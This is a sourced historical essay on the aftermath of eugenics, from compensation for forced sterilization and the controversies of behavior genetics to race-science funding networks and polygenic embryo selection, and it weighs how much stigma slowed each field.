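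In December 2002, the *Winston-Salem Journal* published an investigation of North Carolina's sterilization program. The governor apologized, and the state senate voted unanimously in April 2003 to repeal the state's sterilization law. In 2013, legislators set aside $10 million for victims.

In Japan, lawsuits played a much larger role in securing compensation. Victims began suing in 2018, and in April 2019 parliament passed a law that offered each survivor 3.2 million yen. A month later a court in Sendai found the old sterilization law unconstitutional but refused damages to two victims, as JURIST's *Japan court rules forced sterilization under Eugenics Protection Law was unconstitutional* (2019) reports. The main obstacle in such cases was a 20-year limit on claims. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the law had violated the constitution's protection of individual dignity and that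 applying the time limit would be unjust and unfair, according to JURIST's *Japan top court finds forced sterilisation law unconstitutional* (2024). *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida Regarding the Ruling on a Lawsuit* (2024), in "The World and Japan" Database, contains Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's statement that day on relief for all victims, including those who had not sued. In October parliament raised the payment to 15 million yen, about $100,000 and nearly five times what it had offered before the ruling. It also granted 5 million yen to victims' spouses and 2 million to people forced to have abortions.

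## Behavior genetics, 1960 to 2026

Behavior genetics is the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences in behavior and mental traits, such as intelligence, personality and schizophrenia. Eugenicists had asked many of the same questions, and critics often call the field eugenics under a new name. Geoffrey Miller cites it as a science that stigma has slowed. In his view, left-wing critics deterred students from joining it, cut off its government funding, drove it out of leading journals and limited its influence on policy. The field still has laboratories, journals and an annual conference, so we can check his claim against changes in its membership, funding and output.

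### Estimating the influence of genes

The field's best-known method compares identical twins with fraternal twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic differences found among people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

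Let *h*² be the trait's heritability, meaning the share of its variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. Let *c*² be the share that comes from surroundings the twins have in common, such as their parents' income. The rest, *e*², comes from experiences that only one twin has and from errors of measurement. The expected correlations between twins are then

*r*(identical) = *h*² + *c*²

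*r*(fraternal) = ½*h*² + *c*²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½*h*², so

*h*² = 2 × [*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)]

Suppose test scores correlate at 0.75 between identical twins and 0.50 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.50. Shared environment accounts for 0.25 of the variation (0.75 minus the heritability of 0.50), and the remaining 0.25 is *e*². Heritability describes differences within one population, not how much of any one person's score comes from genes. It can change if schools or incomes become more equal.

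The formula assumes that common surroundings make both kinds of twins equally alike. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more similarly than fraternal twins, in ways that affect the trait, the formula counts the effect as genetic. An extra 0.05 in the identical twins' correlation raises the estimated heritability by 0.10. The formula underestimates heritability when people marry partners who resemble them, because fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic differences.

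Thomas Bouchard, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, tried to avoid the first problem by studying twins who had grown up apart. Starting in 1979, his team examined 137 pairs over twenty years. In 1990 it reported that the IQ scores of identical twins reared apart correlated at about 0.75 on average. That correlation is an estimate of heritability if the twins' separate homes were not unusually similar.

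Researchers can now also measure DNA directly. In a genome-wide association study, they test hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants to see whether each goes with a slightly higher or lower value of a trait. A million independent tests at the usual standard of 1 in 20 would produce about 50,000 false positives, so researchers accept only results that chance would produce less than 5 times in 100 million. Most variants have tiny effects, and one that accounts for 0.01 per cent of the variation in a trait has only an even chance of passing the test in a sample of 300,000 people. Researchers can then add up a person's variants, weighting each by its estimated effect, to get a single number called a polygenic score.

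### Founders who kept their distance from eugenics

Psychologists began comparing the IQs of twins and adopted children in the 1920s. American psychology had already turned against heredity before Hitler took power in 1933, and Nazi crimes then made it harder to return to hereditary explanations. Loehlin (2009), in *History of Behavior Genetics*, quotes a boast that John B. Watson published in 1925, that he could train any healthy infant for any occupation, whatever its ancestry. Watson was a behaviorist, and behaviorism explained people's behavior by what they had learned. These dates only partly support the account in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (2023), which says that Nazi eugenics "squelched" the twin and adoption research and that behaviorism took its place.

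The field took its name from a 1960 textbook, *Behavior Genetics*, by John Fuller and W. R. Thompson. Most of the research it reviewed was on animals, and Fuller and Thompson wrote in the preface that "we considered omitting human studies completely". The sociologist Aaron Panofsky, in *Misbehaving Science* (2014), traces the field back to the 1950s. In an interview for an article on the history website Bunk, he said that its young founders were "very chastened" by the eugenic uses of genetics and wanted to rescue the subject from the legacy of the Nazis. They welcomed researchers who studied fruit flies, dogs and monkeys, as well as psychologists who tested twins. They preferred to ask how genes and behavior interact, and avoided asking how much of a human difference is inherited.

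Behavior geneticists who studied animals probably had a practical reason as well as a fear of the eugenic label. An influential earlier review had argued that geneticists needed species they could breed under controlled conditions, which excluded people. A scientist with no worries about eugenics could therefore have chosen animals too.

Several early leaders of the Behavior Genetics Association had ties to the American Eugenics Society. The association held its first meeting in 1971 and elected the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky as its first regular president while he was chairing the eugenics society's board. Richard Osborne, the temporary president before him, edited the eugenics society's journal, *Social Biology*, which was also the association's official journal until 1974. J. P. Scott, the association's president in 1975, had helped write the eugenics society's 1961 statement of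 its aims.

Ramsden quotes two other early leaders, Irving Gottesman and L. Erlenmeyer-Kimling, who judged in 1971 that Frederick Osborn's eugenics reform movement "may never be able to free itself from the stigma of its past". Both later became officers of the eugenics society under its new name.

Behavior geneticists also used some data collected by eugenicists. In 1965, Sheldon Reed of the University of Minnesota published a large study of intellectual disability based on family records from the Eugenics Record Office, whose files Carnegie's reviewers had dismissed as almost useless thirty years earlier. Reed and his colleagues traced some 80,000 descendants of the original patients' grandparents.

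Behavior genetics is therefore a successor to eugenics in some of its people, data and questions. But eugenics also promoted a programme for deciding who should have children, whereas the Behavior Genetics Association gives its purposes as research, training and public information. Reed, who coined the term "genetic counselling", thought families should make their own decisions and rejected any role for the state. In UCLA Luskin's interview *Aaron Panofsky Explores Controversies in “Misbehaving Science”*, Panofsky said he knew of no education or child welfare policy based on the field's findings. Many early members supported some form of eugenics, but the whole field counts as eugenics only if the word covers any study of inherited human differences.

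### Jensen's article of 1969

Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist, tested the founders' strategy with a long article in the *Harvard Educational Review*. He argued that extra schooling for disadvantaged children had disappointing results, partly because IQ was about 80 per cent heritable. He also suggested that the gap in average IQ between black and white Americans might be partly genetic. Loehlin, a behavior geneticist who had helped found the association, stresses that Jensen called for research on this question and did not claim to have settled it. Opponents disrupted public meetings, and someone slashed tires.

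The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered Jensen with a thought experiment. A gardener sows genetically varied seed in two pots and leaves an essential nutrient out of one. The differences in height within each pot are genetic, but the average difference between the pots comes entirely from the nutrient. High heritability within two groups is therefore no evidence of why their averages differ. Loehlin accepts this but adds that it shows only that the causes within and between groups may differ, and that someone would still have to find out whether they do.

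According to Panofsky, the dispute turned a cooperative field into "an archipelago of mutually distrusting groups". Ramsden describes a similar polarization in the 1970s, when people came to associate "hereditarian" with conservatives and "environmentalist" with the left. Dobzhansky publicly opposed Jensen's conclusions about race, but privately told a colleague in 1972 that he could accept "something like 75 percent" of the views of Jensen and the psychologist Richard Herrnstein.

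Researchers on both sides of the controversy faced hostility. Sandra Scarr of the University of Minnesota thought that environment explained most of the racial gap. She compared black children's scores with blood-group markers of African ancestry and found only weak relationships, which did not support the genetic explanation. She also studied black children adopted by white families. Scarr faced threats and assaults, even though her conclusions were the ones Jensen's critics preferred. When Bouchard taught Jensen's work in a class at Minnesota, protesters picketed him and painted "FIRE BOUCHARD" near his office.

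None of the three had to leave the field. Scarr moved to Yale, where she became the first woman to hold a full professorship in psychology. Administrators at Bouchard's university supported him. Scarr and Bouchard both later served as president of the Behavior Genetics Association. Jensen was still publishing on race and intelligence in 2005. But all three were successful scientists, and we can learn little from their careers about students who may have seen the pickets and chosen another subject.

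There is better evidence that the dispute discouraged research on particular questions. In 1975 Loehlin and two colleagues listed ten ways to study racial differences in ability, but he wrote in 2009 that the public uproar had kept most behavior geneticists from trying. The sociologist Jonathan Harwood also had trouble publishing his argument that social scientists had perhaps gone too far in attacking genetic explanations. In 1981 the editor of a left-wing journal wrote to him that its circle "would have preferred to see the hereditarian baby strangled at birth". The editor was openly expressing moral stigma, but a political journal is weak evidence of how scientific journals behaved.

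### The Maryland conference on genes and crime

In 1992 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, withdrew its support from a conference at the University of Maryland called "Genetic Factors in Crime". The grant was worth $72,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scholars Gather to Debate Genetics-Crime Research*, though some accounts put it slightly higher. In the proposal, which the grant database Grantome reproduces, the organizers planned to discuss methods, law and ethics. They promised to invite historians and philosophers as well as researchers who studied the biology of violence.

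The Congressional Black Caucus and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected to the conference's racial implications. The university accused the NIH of giving in to the two groups. The NIH replied that the organizers had damaged the agency's reputation by misrepresenting the conference's goals, according to the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu in Undark's *Reflecting on the ‘Crime Gene’ Conference, 30 Years Later* (2025). The NIH withdrew its money to protect its reputation, as Miller predicts funders will, and gave that as a reason.

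Stigma delayed the conference by three years and changed who spoke at it, but did not stop it. The conference met in September 1995 at Queenstown, Maryland. Its organizer, David Wasserman, had invited more critics and chosen a less provocative title, "The Meaning and Significance of Research on Genetics and Criminal Behavior". Protesters still entered the meeting rooms on the second day and challenged the speakers. The papers later appeared as a book.

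The loss of the grant also hurt people who shared many of the protesters' doubts. Wasserman considered crime "a very unlikely candidate for direct genetic influence", because societies decide what counts as crime and define it badly. Ogbunu thinks the "bombastic framing" of the original conference may have damaged later work by geneticists who, like him, have no interest in predicting behavior. He names no project that lost money or staff as a result, and he writes that the search for biological causes of antisocial behavior is still intense.

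### Glayde Whitney's address

In 1995 Glayde Whitney, who studied the sense of taste in mice and was president of the Behavior Genetics Association, used his presidential address in Richmond, Virginia, to urge research into genetic causes of racial differences in crime. As evidence he cited a relationship between countries' crime rates and the proportion of black people in their populations. Panofsky reports that Whitney accused doubters of "marx-itis", and that several listeners walked out, including executive committee members sitting at his table. In Loehlin's milder account, Whitney asked colleagues to consider both genetic and environmental explanations but did not explain how they could tell which was right.

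The next day the committee announced that Whitney had not spoken for the association. It later considered removing him from the board. Some members wanted to censure or expel him, but others defended his intellectual freedom and prevailed. Pierre Roubertoux, the incoming president, and Wim Crusio, another committee member, resigned in protest. Several members left for the new International Behavioural and Neural Genetics Society. Whitney later wrote a foreword to the autobiography of the white supremacist David Duke.

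Miller expects people sensitive to disgrace to leave a stigmatized field, and some did. But those who left were the members most willing to punish Whitney, so the association lost some of the people who might have restrained others like him. The split did not last. Loehlin's list of presidents includes Roubertoux for 2007, and IBANGS, the society some members had joined, organized joint online seminars with the Behavior Genetics Association for 2026.

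### Why the critics failed to isolate the provocateurs

Panofsky wanted to explain why so many behavior geneticists defended colleagues whose claims about race they considered unsound. In 1994, Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence and class. Fifty-two researchers, about two dozen of them leading behavior geneticists, then signed a statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that largely supported the book's account of IQ. One signatory told Panofsky that genetic research on racial differences would be "completely uninformative" with the available tools.

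Panofsky argues that critics often condemned the whole field when they could have condemned particular studies. Behavior geneticists feared that the field would be discredited along with its most notorious members, so they decided to "circle the wagons", a phrase that a *Review of Misbehaving Science* in *Medical Anthropology Quarterly* quotes from the book. The divisions after 1969 had also left nobody with enough authority to enforce common standards, so provocative researchers could win publicity, and even build careers on it, without the approval of their more cautious colleagues.

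Other behavior geneticists tried to win acceptance by offering their methods to psychologists, doctors and social scientists. Panofsky calls this "giving the field away". It spread the methods widely, but left behavior geneticists unable to control what others claimed to have found with them.

This explanation fits the Whitney affair well, since his defenders included people who disliked what he had said, but it is harder to show that they acted out of fear for the field. Someone who believes in academic freedom would also have voted against expelling him, and interviews held years later may not be enough to tell principle from self-protection. Panofsky thinks that neither racism nor scientific conviction can explain the whole group's behavior, because its members held varied political views and many doubted the science.

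Behavior geneticists have objected to the idea that controversy defines their work. Loehlin describes "steady scientific progress" and calls questions about group differences an unwelcome distraction for most researchers, who study differences between individuals. Nicholas Martin, who became president after Roubertoux resigned, said that most members tried to stay out of politics and found it galling that "one insensitive person" could undo their efforts in an evening. The *Medical Anthropology Quarterly* review warns that readers of Panofsky's book could mistake occasional disruption for daily life in the field.

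Others answered the critics directly. In 1989 Garland Allen, the historian of the Eugenics Record Office, called modern behavior genetics dangerous and even "fascist". He argued that nobody could study the inheritance of a trait such as criminality without first defining it clearly. The Minnesota psychologist David Lykken replied in *Behavior Genetics Research* that Scandinavian adoption studies did define it clearly, by whether a person appeared in the national police register. That meets Allen's demand, but a police record depends on whom the police catch as well as on what people do.

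### How much the field grew

The Behavior Genetics Association and its journal both grew considerably between the early 1970s and the mid-2000s, according to Loehlin's figures.

| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the association | 69 (1971) | 379, including 109 associates (2004) |
| Full papers in *Behavior Genetics* | 24 (1970) | 66 (2005) |
| Pages in the journal | 274 (1970) | 854 (2005) |
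| Share of papers on human behavior | 27 per cent (1970) | 42 per cent (2005) |
| Share of papers on rodents | 62 per cent (1970) | 21 per cent (2005) |

Each later page had almost twice as many words, so the journal printed about six times as much text. The increase in human research suggests that the founders' caution had faded. The associates were mostly graduate students, so the field was still attracting recruits nine years after Whitney's address.

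Growth alone cannot refute Miller, because the field might have grown faster without stigma. Panofsky suggests neuroscience as a comparison, since it also links biology to behavior but has resisted politicization much better. The Society for Neuroscience began in 1969 with about 500 members and had more than 30,000 by the mid-2000s. The behavior geneticists' association, with 379 members, is tiny by comparison. But this comparison exaggerates the gap, because neuroscience includes much of the research on drugs and brain disease, while many people who use behavior genetics methods work in psychiatry or psychology and belong to other societies.

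**Federal money.** The NIH funded the first formal American training programme in behavior genetics, at Minnesota, in 1966, and similar grants soon went to universities in Colorado and Texas. The grants continued after Jensen's article. In 2003–04 Colorado's Institute for Behavioral Genetics had 58 research grants and 3 training grants, and its faculty published 85 journal articles. This record is hard to reconcile with Miller's claim that stigma cut off government funding. Panofsky, who is not an advocate for the field, told Public Seminar it was sometimes frustrating that genetics "commands so many resources".

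Some subjects did struggle to get funding. Researchers at the University of Minnesota, using much the same methods, could get federal money more easily for addiction than for intelligence. Bouchard applied repeatedly to the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Mental Health for his study of separated twins, but mostly failed. One reviewer thought that rejecting him was the only intellectually defensible choice. Bouchard went as much as $60,000 into debt and took money from private donors, including Wickliffe Draper's Pioneer Fund. In the late 1980s, the National Institute on Drug Abuse invited proposals for biological research on human addiction because nearly all the work it funded was on animals. Bouchard's Minnesota colleagues won support for a large twin study, which was still running in 2022.

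Research on schizophrenia suggests that poor tools also slowed the field's growth. *Mapping research themes and collaborative networks in schizophrenia genetics* (2026) analysed 5,679 publications from 1957 to 2025. There were few before the 1990s, when the number began to rise steadily, and growth accelerated after 2010. These rises followed new laboratory methods and then genome-wide studies. Researchers could study schizophrenia without defending a claim about race, but they still needed a way to find the genes, so the early scarcity may owe as much to poor tools as to stigma.

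Samples have grown even faster than publications. In 2013, the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium published a study of educational attainment in about 127,000 people and found three variants that passed the strict test. By 2022 it had data from about 3 million people and had found nearly 4,000 variants. Panofsky said after his book came out that scientists did not widely accept any discovery of a gene for normal behavior. That is no longer true, though each variant has a very small effect and many work partly through the family environment.

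Miller's claim about journals is also weak, since Bouchard's main results appeared in *Science* and leading journals have published the largest genome-wide studies. His claim about policy is stronger, and Panofsky agrees that the field has had little direct effect there. But stigma is only one possible reason. Officials may have found little in the research that they could use, because a high heritability estimate does not show what a school should teach.

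### Volunteers and access to data

The field's history may still make it harder to recruit volunteers from some groups. A 2022 twin study, *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study®*, attributes the shortage of non-white participants in behavioral and psychiatric genetics partly to the legacy of racist ideas and policies. Genome-wide studies have also contributed to the shortage, because they have usually left out people without European ancestry to avoid mistaking differences in ancestry for effects of genes. Findings from these samples are less reliable for people of other ancestries.

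Restricted access to existing data is another possible barrier. James Lee, a behavior geneticist at Minnesota, complained in *City Journal* in 2022 that the NIH was blocking access to an important genetic database for some research on intelligence and education. Such a refusal can do more damage now than a rejected grant did in 1979, because Bouchard could start his twin study with borrowed money, but no single researcher can collect DNA from 300,000 people.

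## Race-and-intelligence research and embryo selection

Behavior genetics kept its laboratories and students, but research on racial differences in intelligence became a marginal field. It came to depend largely on one private foundation, and few universities wanted to be associated with it. Companies that rank embryos by predicted health, height or intelligence have fared much better. Although they share one of Francis Galton's aims, improving heredity by selection, one of them has advertised its service in the New York subway.

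### The Pioneer Fund's grants

The Pioneer Fund, which Wickliffe Draper endowed in 1937, outlived the Eugenics Record Office by more than eighty years. *History of the Pioneer Fund* (2024), by HOPE not hate, a British group that campaigns against the far right, reports that the fund's board members and grantees opposed the desegregation of the American South after the war. Draper's endowment grew through successful investments, so the fund did not have to win over the public or a government agency and could keep paying for work that other funders avoided.

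A few people received much of the money. Arthur Jensen, whose 1969 article on race and IQ had divided behavior geneticists, got more than $1 million over three decades, according to *Pioneer Fund*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organization. Roger Pearson got about $2 million. He had founded the Northern League, which recruited former SS members, and in 1978 he became editor of *Mankind Quarterly*, the main journal of the fund's researchers. President Ronald Reagan thanked him in a 1984 letter for his "valuable service".

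The Pioneer Fund also supported research that other scientists took seriously, including the Texas Adoption Project, a study of adopted children and their families, and Thomas Bouchard's study of separated twins. Bouchard took the fund's money and still published in leading journals.

Universities found it hard to keep the Pioneer Fund out. Linda Gottfredson and Jan Blits of the University of Delaware won an arbitration case in their dispute with the university over Pioneer money, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Pioneer sparks debate at Delaware* (1994). Gottfredson was then studying job-related aptitudes on which, she claimed, "races seem to differ the most". Some grants went instead to non-profit organizations that existed to support a particular academic, according to the encyclopedia article *Pioneer Fund*. But from 2011 to 2016 the University of Arizona was the only American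 university still taking the fund's money, according to a more hostile wiki article, also called *Pioneer Fund*. The wiki article is a weak source, but its claim fits other accounts of the fund's dwindling grants.

### *Mankind Quarterly* and national IQs

*Mankind Quarterly* first appeared in 1961 and gave the fund's researchers somewhere to publish. A 1962 article described Black people as temperamentally unfit for citizenship in a democracy. The historian William Tucker, quoted by HOPE not hate, objected that real scientific journals do not print the same conclusions "again and again".

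The British psychologist Richard Lynn, a professor at the University of Ulster, edited the journal for a time and said he wanted to "have a go at the rehabilitation of eugenics". He ranked countries by average IQ, with Europeans scoring 100 and Africans 70. His critics found that he had ignored African samples with higher scores and based his figure for Congo on 88 children. Such faults would discredit research on any subject. Other scholars have still cited Lynn almost 4,500 times since 2019. Some were presumably criticizing him, but he clearly had readers well beyond his own small field.

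The fund shrank in the 2010s. In 2010 it gave away $537,709, about 60 per cent of it to its own president, the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, and to Lynn. Rushton died in 2012. Lynn took over and soon awarded himself $1.2 million, nearly half of what the fund had held at its height early in the century. In 2021 it made a single grant, of $11,000, and in four of the ten years before the 2024 exposé it gave nothing. Stigma may have discouraged new donors, but the fund's leaders also spent much of the endowment on themselves.

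### The Human Diversity Foundation

In November 2022 Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish writer on race and intelligence who was close to Lynn, registered a company in Wyoming called the Human Diversity Foundation. HOPE not hate's *Race Science Inc* describes how a reporter posed as a wealthy investor for six months and recorded the company's leaders. They said they had taken over *Mankind Quarterly* and what was left of the Pioneer Fund, which had reported assets of $277,873. Matthew Frost, who founded the company's online magazine, *Aporia*, said they had not set up a charity because it would have to publish its accounts, and journalists would read them.

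Most of the known money came from Andrew Conru, an American who had made his fortune from dating websites and gave $1.3 million. He withdrew his support when the *Guardian* approached him, according to *Revealed*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the newspaper's report. His withdrawal fits Geoffrey Miller's prediction that respectable investors will abandon a stigmatized field. Draper never had to worry about exposure, and after his death there was no donor to withdraw the endowment.

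The company's research team had about ten members, who met by video every week to share ideas and access to genetic data. Several people in the network had lost university posts. Cleveland State University dismissed Bryan Pesta in 2022 for misusing genetic data. Marietta College in Ohio dismissed Bo Winegard, later *Aporia*'s executive editor, during a scandal over his views on race. A journal also retracted a 2020 paper of his because it relied on Lynn's IQ figures. Moral stigma and scientific discredit are hard to separate in these cases. Cleveland State and the journal both gave scientific or ethical reasons, but people might not have checked the work so closely if the subject had been less offensive.

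The team tried to publish in ordinary journals before turning to its own. Kirkegaard told colleagues that a paper on "international dysgenics", a supposed genetic decline of populations, had little chance unless Pesta could "make the words soft and sweet". Frederick Osborn had given eugenicists similar advice in the 1930s. The team sometimes succeeded. In 2024 Kirkegaard and a colleague, Davide Piffer, published an article on IQ in *Twin Research and Human Genetics*, a Cambridge University Press journal, and *PLOS ONE* published a paper that the company had paid for.

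The field was therefore left with a handful of researchers, a journal and very little money, but its members still had some influence on the public. In 2022 a gunman who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo, New York, wrote a manifesto that cited a paper by Piffer on race and intelligence. *Aporia* had 14,000 subscribers, and Edward Dutton, a YouTuber on the company's payroll, had 110,000. Frost boasted that important people in Westminster, Washington and Silicon Valley read the magazine, but he had created it and so had reason to exaggerate.

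Politicians have also used similar language without relying on the journal. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* cites Donald Trump's remark in October 2024 that immigration had brought "a lot of bad genes" into the United States. Cornelissen (2024), in *A new ‘race science’ network is linked to a history of eugenics*, sees the Human Diversity Foundation as a continuation of groups that have defended eugenics since the Second World War. On that view, the stigma kept the subject small for sixty years but did not end it.

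### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. In polygenic embryo screening, a laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each embryo, and a computer calculates the embryo's polygenic score in the same way as an adult's. The parents use the scores to decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. They can choose only among combinations of their own genes, because the procedure doesn't edit DNA.

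The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

gain = *i* × *r* × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the trait among siblings, a measure of how widely they differ, and *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait among siblings. The number *i* is how many standard deviations the highest of several random draws lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

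IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population. If half of the variance lies within families, then *s* is 15 × √½, or 10.6. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, published a model in September 2026 that accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in intelligence among siblings, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The correlation *r* is the square root of 0.19, or 0.436. With ten embryos the expected gain is

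1.54 × 0.436 × 10.6 = 7.1 IQ points

Nucleus's own figure is 7.2 points. The company has publicized a larger figure of 14.3 points, which is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents would gain that much only if they would otherwise have chosen the lowest of the ten.

The accuracy of the score is in dispute. The geneticist's blog post The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts a widely used earlier score at 4.9 per cent of the variation in IQ within families, and argues that 14 per cent is the most that such scores could reach. Nucleus reports more than this supposed maximum. Part of the difference may come from how each estimate allows for errors in the intelligence tests. The formula gives these expected gains over an average embryo, in IQ points:

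| Embryos to choose from | Earlier score (4.9 per cent) | The Infinitesimal's maximum (14 per cent) | Nucleus's model (19 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that an outside analysis put Nucleus's real advantage at about 5 IQ points. The essay *Embryo selection* calculated a gain of about 3 points from choosing among ten embryos with the best polygenic score available in 2016, so the scores have improved even on the sceptical estimate.

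These are averages, so a single family could easily be disappointed. If Nucleus's 19 per cent is right, its model leaves 81 per cent of the variation among siblings unexplained. The top-scoring embryo of ten would then grow up to have a higher IQ than a sibling with an average score about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 adult siblings of European ancestry, not on children born after selection.

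Predictions of disease raise a different problem, because even a large relative reduction in the risk of a rare disease prevents few cases. Choosing an embryo by its score could cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 per cent, according to *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), by the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine. But only 0.34 per cent of Americans have the disease, so the absolute risk would fall by 0.12 percentage points, and more than 800 couples would have to select an embryo to prevent one case. Couples with a family history of a disease start from a higher risk and could gain more.

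Selection may also have side effects. One gene can influence several traits, so parents who select for one trait might unknowingly select against another. Many IVF patients also have too few embryos for a ranking to matter much.

### Who buys and who pays

The first companies in the market, Genomic Prediction and Orchid, predicted only disease. They refused to select for traits such as height and IQ, although their technology could easily have done so, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Nucleus broke with this restraint in June 2025. Herasight also predicts IQ, height and longevity.

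Nucleus charges about $6,000 to score up to 20 embryos. Screening can cost as much as $50,000, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Parents also pay for IVF, which costs tens of thousands of dollars per cycle. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, does not cover it, according to Live Science (2026). By May 2026 the companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and had helped to create dozens or possibly hundreds of babies, a tiny share of births.

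The customers NPR interviewed mostly wanted to avoid disease. Christian Ward, a tax accountant in Las Vegas, has type 1 diabetes and did not want to pass it on. Max Reilly, a Canadian, was worried about Alzheimer's, but he and his wife also hoped for the most intelligent children possible. He found it hard to imagine not wanting to be "a little bit smarter". Neither man wanted to improve a population or keep anyone else from having children, so an accusation of eugenics would probably seem irrelevant to them.

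Well-known investors have openly backed Nucleus, including Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of the billionaire Peter Thiel, and Samsung Next, an investment arm of the Korean electronics company. Nucleus has raised $32 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Nucleus Genomics*. That is about 25 times what Conru secretly gave the Human Diversity Foundation. Miller expects large companies to avoid a field that might damage their reputation, but Samsung evidently did not think embryo screening would damage its own.

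### Opposition from doctors and regulators

Professional societies have been much less welcoming than investors. ASRM advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening outside supervised research. It considers selection for height, intelligence or eye color outside the scope of reproductive medicine and declines to discuss it further. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and two European societies also consider clinical use premature. ACMG published its statement in November 2023, more than a year before Nucleus began selling IQ predictions for embryos.

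Their objections are mainly scientific. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American college, told NPR that the evidence does not support the scores' "accuracy, their safety or their clinical value". *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer risk, compared choosing embryos by score with choosing them by the usual visual grading. The two methods typically picked embryos only about 10 to 12 points apart in the score ranking, and nobody knows whether that difference would make a child healthier. Earlier, *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021) had concluded from a mathematical model that such screening would bring few benefits.

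On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found no proof that the company could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The company was still selling its embryo screening service in December, when CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) covered the ethical objections to it.

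Scientists' disapproval has therefore done much less damage to embryo selection than it did to the Eugenics Record Office. Carnegie's reviewers advised the one institution that paid for the office. The medical societies can make some clinics reluctant, but parents can send an embryo's DNA data directly to Nucleus, and neither they nor the investors need a society's permission.

### Whether embryo selection is eugenics

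Critics have tried to attach the stigma of eugenics to embryo selection. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025), a post on the stem cell blog The Niche, calls it "a direct path toward eugenics". Katie Hasson, who directs the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering, fears a project of "producing a superior form of humanity". Others object to the effects on families. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that the companies push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) warns that some families are buying a possible advantage that others cannot afford. Conservatives have also objected, as in the Heritage Foundation's *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*.

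Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, which he says offers "genetic optimization", replies that parents do not want a "superbaby", only a child who is "a better version of themselves". This defence is strongest for disease, since a couple trying to spare a child schizophrenia has little in common with Harry Laughlin, who wanted the state to decide who could have children. It is weaker for intelligence, and Sadeghi's marketing undermines it. He promoted the new models by saying that AI is getting smarter and "Now, humanity can, too", which is a promise about the species rather than one couple's child.

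Selecting embryos for intelligence can fairly be called eugenics even when no one is compelled to do it. It closely resembles Hermann Muller's plan for "germinal choice", which was also voluntary and which both he and his opponents regarded as eugenics. But forced sterilization was wrong chiefly because officials did it to people against their will, and that objection does not apply to parents choosing among their own embryos.

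Some writers now defend the word "eugenics" itself. The magazine *Aporia* has published an article by the evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman headlined "You're probably a eugenicist". Another *Aporia* article, *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, reported that Herasight's score works almost 90 per cent as well within families as between them. Such coverage does not make Herasight responsible for the magazine's views on race, but people whom universities had shut out now had a growing industry to write about, with a better reputation than their own.

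The embryo companies still avoid the word "eugenics", but they do little to hide the idea. In 1968 Osborn wanted to recruit superior sperm donors without mentioning superiority, whereas Nucleus ran subway advertisements that read "Have your best baby".

### Patrons and customers

Research on race and intelligence produced little that most people would buy. Dutton's newsletter brought in about $62,400 a year, but its readers were paying for commentary, and nobody needed the research for a practical purpose. It was cheap enough for a few patrons to sustain, and it shrank when they died, spent the money or were scared off. Embryo selection, like AI, has customers who want the product for themselves. A critic who hopes to stigmatize it has to persuade hundreds of couples, most of whom are thinking about their own child's health and can buy the service privately.

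Embryo selection would probably face less stigma than race-and-intelligence research even if nobody paid for it, because most people find claims that some races are less intelligent far more offensive than an attempt to avoid diabetes. Companies have openly marketed predictions of embryos' intelligence only since 2025, and children chosen this way are still too young for a meaningful IQ test. If they turn out no more intelligent than their siblings, the companies could lose their customers even without stigma.

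## How much of the decline of eugenics was due to stigma

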